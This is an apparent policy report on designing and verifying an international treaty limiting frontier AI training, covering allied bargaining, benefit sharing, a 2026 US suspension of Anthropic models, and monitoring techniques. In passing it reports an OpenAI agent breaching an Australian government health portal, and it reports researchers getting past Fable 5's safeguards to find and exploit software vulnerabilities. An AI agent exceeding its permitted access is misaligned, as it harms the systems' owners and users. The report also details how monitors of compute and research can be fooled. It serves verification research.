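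Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem as well. Most governments, including the American one, don't formally recognise it as a state, and Beijing would refuse to sign a treaty that treated it as one. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and drafters could use a similar label. Taiwan could instead apply the rules through its own export laws without signing, but it would then have no vote on the decisions it carried out. Taiwan might also fear that Washington would reduce its support for the island in exchange for Chinese limits on AI.

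The cost to suppliers depends on the type of limit. A cap on the size of each training run would leave plenty of demand for chips that run existing models. But under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Most of the lost sales would fall on TSMC and its suppliers, and their governments would be right to ask why two customers should decide how much these companies can produce.

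The Gulf states have a similar interest in what the treaty leaves legal. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could earn money by running models for customers in Asia and Africa even if the treaty barred it from very large training runs. But it needs American chips, and in November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres abroad. A treaty that guaranteed chips for permitted work might give the Gulf states more certainty than they have now.

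### How existing partnerships differ from a treaty

The United States already works with many of these governments on chips and AI. Those arrangements restrict outsiders or help members build AI faster, without restricting the members' own laboratories. In 2023, for example, the Dutch and Japanese governments responded to American pressure by requiring licences for more kinds of chipmaking machine. This made it harder for China to produce advanced chips but did not limit what Dutch, Japanese or American companies could train. Pax Silica, a newer partnership between the United States and its allies, aims to secure supplies of rare metals for AI development, according to SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*.

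The September 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Britain is openly about speed. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain, the AI section is titled "Accelerating AI Innovation". The two governments intend to build powerful AI infrastructure, give researchers more compute and run joint research programmes. They also plan to use their evaluation expertise, partly to help people adopt AI.

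A treaty would require much more of its members than a supply arrangement does. They would have to restrict their own companies, admit inspectors and, if China kept to the limits, perhaps sell it chips or machines that they now withhold. The benefit, restraint in other countries' data centres, would also be harder to confirm. Members would need verification to know they were getting it, whereas partners in a supply arrangement can see whether the metals or chips have arrived.

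Some allies might dislike rewarding China at all. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI out of authoritarian governments' hands, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, said the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. Beijing could plausibly accept an equal ceiling with relief from chip controls, but that deal would frustrate both aims.

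### What other governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal for international oversight of frontier AI. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal remained open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

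The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to consider a new global body that could write standards, help check compliance and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds. They also say oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

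The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Japan, South Korea and India were not on the original list of signatories either, so the Netherlands was the only major chip supplier from the table to sign. The appeal is not binding, sets no thresholds and doesn't ask for a limit on training. A meeting of states after a model crosses a threshold could end without any decision. Still, an institution that can verify what developers are doing is one of the main things a treaty would need, and 20 governments have now said they are willing to discuss one.

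France did not join the September appeal but produced its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the resulting Paris Call, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Bessent and the British and Japanese leaders took part, but the report doesn't list their countries among the signatories. Seven companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

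The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, including for loss of control, and a public collection of non-sensitive results. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders examine their systems and to build ways to shut those systems down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm that crosses borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

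These governments don't all want the same rules. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more cooperation on evaluating risks but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Japan also wants to host an AI summit, and Macron endorsed the idea in talks in April, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). So Japan might accept common limits more readily if it could write its own domestic rules and had a visible role in the diplomacy.

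The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission's president signed the September appeal, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The EU would probably want a treaty to recognise compliance with the Act, so that European companies didn't face two sets of tests. The Act doesn't cap training, so a treaty that did would need new European law.

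### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's proposal shows how the United States could combine these governments' interests into one offer. He took the idea from President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming.

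The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to help countries use nuclear technology and to check that they didn't use that help for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this exchange of help for checks more explicit. In Chips for Peace, advanced AI chips take the place of enriched uranium as the scarce material that suppliers can offer or refuse.

The first of members' three commitments would be to regulate frontier AI at home, under consistent standards that deal only with catastrophic risks. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities before deploying it. Common rules would determine whether and how they could release a model that had such abilities, and each country could regulate other models as it liked. Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, which should identify likely frontier developers without burdening anyone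 else.

The second commitment is benefit sharing, under which the countries that stand to gain most from AI would help spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe argues that AI tends to reward whoever is ahead, so countries that start late may find it harder to catch up, and that people whose work AI replaces may own too little to live on. He adds that a generous American offer would compete with Chinese development aid. He wants the recipients to say what they would find attractive and to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

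The third commitment is non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous systems from non-members. Members would protect model parameters from theft and coordinate their export controls. They might also build mechanisms into chips to prevent certain uses, though O'Keefe calls this more speculative. At first the group could resemble COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It could later extend the controls to cloud computing and the parameters of high-risk models, with procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

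Benefit sharing compensates members for accepting regulation, and non-proliferation stops a country outside the group from undermining both. An international organisation would write the standards, but members would put them into national law, since governments are, in O'Keefe's view, too protective of their AI industries to let a global body regulate them directly. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

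Chips for Peace regulates dangerous models but doesn't slow development in general. A laboratory could train a much larger model every year as long as each one met the safety standards. To turn the plan into the treaty discussed here, drafters would have to add a cap or a rule on pacing. Members would then be giving up more, so they would expect more in return.

O'Keefe acknowledges other weaknesses in the plan. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so denying them does more damage. Arms control bodies have often been short of money. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may be unwilling to regulate their own military projects. He leaves open whether members must be democracies, and accepts that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and stayed out. That concern has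 grown since 2024, as China is now buying few of the American chips it is allowed to buy.

### How benefits could reward members, and how they could end

The nuclear precedent includes a serious failure. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor using heavy water from the United States, both provided for peaceful purposes. O'Keefe warns that a country might similarly accept AI chips or model parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits therefore differ in how much of their value a member would keep after a breach, as well as in how much they are worth to begin with.

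**Access to models** is the easiest benefit to withdraw. The developer could offer subsidised use, adapt a model to local languages, or reserve computing capacity so that a country's hospitals and schools weren't cut off when demand was high. If the model ran in the developer's data centres, the developer could close the country's accounts within minutes. The country would keep whatever it had learned or built, including any model it had trained by distillation. But it would lose more if its public services had come to depend on the access. That dependence would make the threat of withdrawal a strong deterrent, but it would also make the access frightening to accept.

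Many governments would prefer **chips** because they could use them without asking anyone, but chips are much harder to take back. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million and could complete a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so a gift of that size would give a member the means to break the treaty. Suppliers could stop deliveries and repairs, but existing chips would keep working for years. Renting a member the same computing power in another country would avoid this problem but would leave the member dependent on its host.

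**Money** is flexible, and donors can pay it in instalments that stop after a breach, though they can't recover what the member has already spent. Raising enough is difficult. If AI revenue were $500 billion a year, a 1 per cent levy would raise $5 billion. That is only 83 cents each for six billion people, but it could matter a good deal if spent on testing laboratories, electricity supplies or training for a few dozen countries. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sets the much more ambitious aim of distributing income from AI equitably, which would need far larger transfers than any government has offered.

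**Votes** cost no money to offer, but the United States and China would have to give up some control. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-seat board reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives supplier countries a regular voice, while other members compete for the rest. An AI body could reserve seats for chip suppliers in the same way. It could also require separate majorities of donors and recipients on questions of money, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund does. The nuclear agency can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote, but losing the right to vote is a mild punishment for a country that has decided to ignore the rules.

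No single package of benefits would suit every country. The Dutch government doesn't need cash and would care more about a vote on the rules for chipmaking machines. Kenya, which signed the September appeal, might care more about access and technical training. O'Keefe suggests letting countries choose from several forms of benefit, which seems sensible as long as the choices don't include large numbers of chips that a member could keep after leaving.

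Benefits that Washington could cancel at will would deter cheating, but they would be poor compensation because a member could follow every rule and still lose them. This happened in December 2025 with a looser arrangement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States suspended, saying Britain first had to make significant progress in trade talks. According to SITA, American officials were frustrated about British rules on food and industrial goods. A treaty could limit this risk by letting members withdraw benefits only after a joint body had confirmed a breach of the AI rules.

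### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

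The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, although American government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

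On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 with officials on behalf of its other partners, including those abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved.

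The practical harm abroad was probably modest. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's older models kept working, and Americans lost access too. But the episode is good evidence that other countries depend on US decisions, because one private letter cut off a product in every country and foreign governments had no formal way to object. It also gave foreign customers a reason to consider Chinese open-weight models, which neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off.

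Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT. He urged Washington to share the technology and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Distrust had been growing before June. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reported that the European Commission had already unveiled a package on technological sovereignty that month.

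Britain had a similar experience in the autumn, when Washington asked American developers not to give the AI Security Institute their unreleased models and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the request after a British minister lobbied against it, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI standards, and the institute's expertise is the country's best qualification for that role. A treaty that gave allied testers a right of access would protect that expertise if Washington changed its policy again.

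### Would a treaty lock in American dominance?

The obvious objection for many governments is that a US-led treaty would make a temporary American lead permanent. Countries with weaker laboratories would promise not to catch up, countries without laboratories would depend on American companies for access, and the United States would lead the body that wrote the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the coalition's decisions, but no other member could.

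Supporters can reply that American dominance is likely even without a treaty, because so much of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States. An equal ceiling would restrain the American laboratories first. A French company could still train models up to that ceiling, while its leading competitors could no longer pull further ahead. This reply is convincing for an equal ceiling but not for a freeze at current levels, which would legally require Mistral to stay behind OpenAI.

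The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a plan, written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian institutes, for smaller powers to catch up together by pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent. An equal ceiling would let the partners build a shared model as large as an American one, but a freeze would ban the project before it started. If Washington insisted on keeping a lead, it could instead offer the partners guaranteed access to American models, but after June they would want more than a promise.

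Other countries would also arguably have more say inside a treaty than outside one. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, Australia had no part in deciding how the company tested its agents. Membership could give it incident reports, access to evaluations and a vote on standards. The value of membership depends on the voting rules. If Washington and Beijing could block every proposal, other members would gain information but very little power.

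Chip suppliers can bargain for more than that, because a treaty without them would work badly. The Netherlands and Japan could refuse to change their export rules until they had a vote on chipmaking equipment. Countries with no laboratories or chip factories can't make a comparable threat. Their main leverage is their number, which matters if the treaty needs broad legitimacy or if a developer could move to any country that hadn't joined. O'Keefe's idea of involving recipients from the start would help them, but they would still have to rely on the generosity of suppliers with the power to exclude them.

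The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that most countries will accept an unequal bargain. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet almost every country has joined. In return, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament, which many of them complain the five haven't kept. India refused to join because it regarded the treaty as discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built them.

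Like the nuclear treaty, an AI treaty could have well over a hundred members and still leave a few of the most capable countries outside. India is again an important case, since it has the engineers to attempt a frontier model and hasn't signed the September appeal. Its main complaint about the nuclear treaty was that the rules favoured the countries that got weapons first, and an equal ceiling on AI would remove that objection. If Washington wanted unequal limits, it could reduce the resentment by setting a date for them to become equal, though American companies would then know when their protection would end.

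## Checking that countries comply

A country that accepts a limit will want to know whether the others are keeping to it. For a compute cap, inspectors would count the AI chips, locate them, confirm how they are being used and search for undeclared ones. If the treaty also restricts research, they would have to monitor people and code as well. Governments could begin counting chips and visiting sites soon after signing, but the tools for checking how chips are used have mostly worked only in small experiments and simulations.

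| Step | What inspectors would see | What could stay secret | Main remaining error | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Factory, packaging and delivery records | What the chips do | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Locate them | Chips on site, camera footage, signal delays | Models, code and data | Chips that move between visits, forged signals | Visits possible now, remote checks not yet secure |
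| Confirm their use | Power readings, network traffic, samples of declared work | Most code and data, if the analysis stays on site | Forbidden training hidden among permitted work | Early tests |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity records, purchases, tips | The inside of a site, until someone enters it | Small sites and well-concealed larger ones | Works for most large sites |
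| Watch restricted research | Research plans, interviews, code that software has flagged | The rest of the code | Small experiments by a few people | Interviews and tips possible now, automated checks not yet |

A government that wants to cheat will choose the step where it is least likely to get caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, concludes that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, a government that cheats at a hidden one faces a 30 per cent risk of getting caught, which is below the 41 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier worked example.

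### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is technically feasible today. If the parties lost track of the chips, they could halt production, since only a handful of plants would have to stop. The paper does not address whether the owners and host governments would agree.

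Older chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. More work would probably reduce the untraced 4.5 million to about a million. That is only 5 per cent of the world's stock, but 1,000 of them would be enough to break a cap as low as the MIRI draft's. Intelligence agencies may have better figures than Epoch, which relies on public sources.

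Inspectors could visit declared data centres almost immediately, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an overview from MIRI. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several data centres can work together on one model. These visits would reveal the size of a country's AI industry but nothing about its models.

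The number of visits looks manageable if the treaty covers only large sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, though it probably missed some. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 AI chips. Many of these hold no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do.

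Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as new but not invasive, and suggests that enforcing export controls would be a good way to test techniques for a later treaty. The tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act could be such a test.

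The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and they think chips probably need stronger protection before governments can rely on the method. Until then, remote checks could help inspectors decide which sites to visit but couldn't replace the visits.

### Confirming what the chips do

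Under most caps, a data centre could legally run finished models for customers (inference), train small models and do scientific calculations. Inspectors would have to check that these jobs account for nearly all of its computing. In "compute accounting", the operator declares each job and the chip-hours it took, and inspectors check that the total matches the site's capacity. They also re-run random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust and compare the results. If an operator had falsified a tenth of the pieces, 30 random checks would include at least one false piece 96 per cent of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognise that piece as false, and Baker and colleagues list fabricated work that passes a re-run as an unsolved problem.

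Some computing will always remain unexplained, so an accounting method that is good enough for a high cap may be useless for a low one. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent use, do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling, but it is only 0.3 per cent of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

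Power use offers evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's declarations. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The method distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models the classifier hadn't seen.

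Chips also report their own power use and activity, so inspectors could use those readings instead of installing probes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this method on nine types of chip. The method was about 98 per cent accurate against honest operators, but detection fell to 43 per cent against the most effective disguise. Gargiulo adds that an operator could falsify the chip's readings, whereas an outside probe doesn't rely on them.

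Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe to record permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise forbidden training. Inspectors using this method wouldn't have to foresee every way of disguising training. In the November test, also on one H200, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

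Even at that false-alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The test also used a small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. More seriously, Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session as carefully as the probe.

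Monitoring under a treaty might have to rely on a single power meter for a server rack or a whole building. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests software that looks for this pattern in simulated readings from such a meter. With five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

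The best disguise concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. Anyone cheating would therefore need about two to four times as many chips or as much time, which might expose them in other ways. These results are encouraging, but they come from a computer model of a data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

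Power readings also don't show whether a training run is legal. They would be most useful at a site whose operator had declared that it does no training. For such sites, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but an outside link just fast enough to deliver text to customers, so the group couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. This would require only small changes to existing technology and no access to code.

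Limiting connections between groups of chips works much better against frontier training runs than against small ones. At the rates used above, a group of 128 chips would need about 310 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴. If the treaty set a low cap on training compute, inspectors would still have to check what each group was doing.

### Six ways to catch the same violation

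Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and proposed six layers of verification. Security features built into chips could log what the chips do. Devices on the network could record the data passing between chips, and outside sensors could measure power or other physical signals. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. When fully developed, each layer should be able to check both declared and undeclared computing, so that the failure of one doesn't ruin the whole system.

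The layers also protect one another. Defeating a chip's security features requires engineers to find a flaw or alter the design, and any of them might reveal the plan. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could employ fewer people, but it would still need builders, technicians and suppliers.

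If six independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. But the layers are only partly independent, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spying all at once. If the six layers were equivalent to only three independent ones, the chance of detection would fall to 66 per cent.

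Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Chip security is a particular problem because manufacturers can't repair many hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network devices could be added to existing chips, but precise accounting might require millions of them.

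Baker and colleagues would start with development and pilot programmes, then have the best available experts attack the designs, and only then begin mass production. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected from a funding round announced in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total would buy only about 450 H100s. More money would clearly help, but testing and manufacture would still take time.

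Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated that most of the methods in their 2024 overview needed years of research and development. The most promising exception was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. The 2026 tests on single chips and simulated data centres suggest that the field is still at an early stage.

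The MIRI overview assumes that well-resourced governments will try to deceive inspectors. Baker and colleagues also consider determined states, but they study only cases where thousands of chips run for several months. Scher and Thiergart think a cheating government might spread a training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. They are still hopeful that an agreement could work soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Much of the difficulty would then be diplomatic rather than technical, because negotiators would have to persuade governments to open their data centres.

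### Finding a hidden data centre

Suppose a government builds a secret data centre with 100,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The site would draw 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that capacity, the chips together would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute used for GPT-4, would take about 145 days.

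Such a site would leave many traces. The chips alone would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. Satellites could photograph the construction work and the cooling equipment, and infrared images might reveal the heat. Electricity records would show a large load that hardly changed between day and night. These signs wouldn't prove that the building contained AI chips, since some cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts with a similarly steady load. To confirm it, inspectors would have to go inside or find someone who knew what the building contained.

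Smaller sites leave fewer traces and can still complete smaller training runs quickly. The times in the table are based on the same assumptions about the chips, and the list of outward signs comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | Power | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 145 days | 7 hours | Very large power supply and cooling plant |
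| 10,000 | 14 MW | 4 years | 3 days | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 40 years | 29 days | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 400 years | 9.5 months | Ordinary air conditioning, and room for everything in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts when nobody is hiding them. The figure is based on one test of image-recognition software, which found all the data centres above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, but a government that tried hard to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 or more. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out even 100,000, though they expect that to be difficult.

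A ban on runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore much easier to check than the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator would need either a huge site or several years, and a run that long would give whistleblowers and spies more chances to expose it. But 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month, at a site that looks like many others.

Better algorithms will gradually reduce the number of chips a violation requires. If training efficiency triples each year, about 7,000 chips could match the original 100,000 after two and a half years. Their site would draw about 10 megawatts, the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, this would take about 14 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that growing compute also shortens the time other countries have to respond to a secret advance. A treaty would therefore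 need its best detection methods early, while a violation still requires a conspicuous building.

### Watching people and ideas

Research restrictions could slow that improvement in efficiency, but they would be harder to check than a cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so he considers them effectively undetectable.

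Small experiments aren't enough to build a frontier model. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so researchers need larger runs to find out which ones still work. Inspectors could review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for undeclared methods. This would stop a secret team from using its discoveries on the biggest known clusters, though the team could still use them on a hidden one.

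Scher lists 28 measures. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous methods and models from spreading. Some of the measures, such as training researchers in the rules, are preventive and aren't verification in the usual sense.

To detect secret projects, he would rely first on whistleblowers and intelligence work. One model is the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. That official might intimidate the researcher, so researchers would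 still need a private channel to inspectors.

Declared laboratories are easier to watch than undeclared ones. They could register research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors and admit full-time auditors, as American nuclear power plants have done since 1978. An AI system could screen all their code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most of the code secret. But inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the screening system. Scher thinks whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to introduce, while checks on chip use need much more research.

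Making frontier research illegal could help even if detection remained poor, since most companies and researchers would obey the law. Scher informally guesses that worldwide effort on this research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this speculative, and the estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if a government authorised a secret project. The people who stayed in such a project might also be among the most capable.

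AI systems could reduce the need for human researchers. A secret project might then need only chips and a copy of a model good enough to do the research, with few employees who could report it. Scher therefore treats hidden data centres as the hardest problem for research restrictions too. Inspectors could more easily justify reading everything an AI system writes than monitoring a human researcher, but they could only do this for systems running on chips they know about.

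The powers that would make a research ban enforceable are also dangerous. Secret informants, computer monitoring and searches of researchers' property could help a government suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Such a judge would give researchers some protection from foreign inspectors, but much less from their own government.

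### Inspection without disclosure

Any country that admits inspectors, not only China, risks exposing commercial and military secrets. A frontier model's parameters can fit on a few storage drives, so one dishonest inspector could steal the result of years of work. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

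A dispute over inspectors' access could prevent an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That summer, the two countries and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

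Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is genuine without revealing the data. With these techniques, a Chinese laboratory could show that its largest training run was below the cap without revealing the model or the code. Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing that is meant to make this possible. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to test models confidentially.

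Testing is much easier between cooperative partners than between rival governments. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. The inspected country might exploit such a flaw to fake a result, and the inspecting country might use it to steal a model. Each would also worry that the other had tampered with the chips during manufacture.

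The two countries could instead build a small computing centre that both protect. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the building and everything that left it, including the staff and any electronic signals. The centre would take in sensitive data and release only an agreed result, perhaps a single "yes" or "no". The arrangement depends heavily on guards and locks, which security services understand better than the inner workings of an AI chip.

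Devices on the network could collect the evidence for such a centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a computing cluster's traffic and makes digital fingerprints, short codes that would expose any later change to the data. It doesn't address undeclared chips. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, describes a recording device simple enough for people to inspect physically. The monitored country would watch everything the device sends out, so it could detect an attempt at spying.

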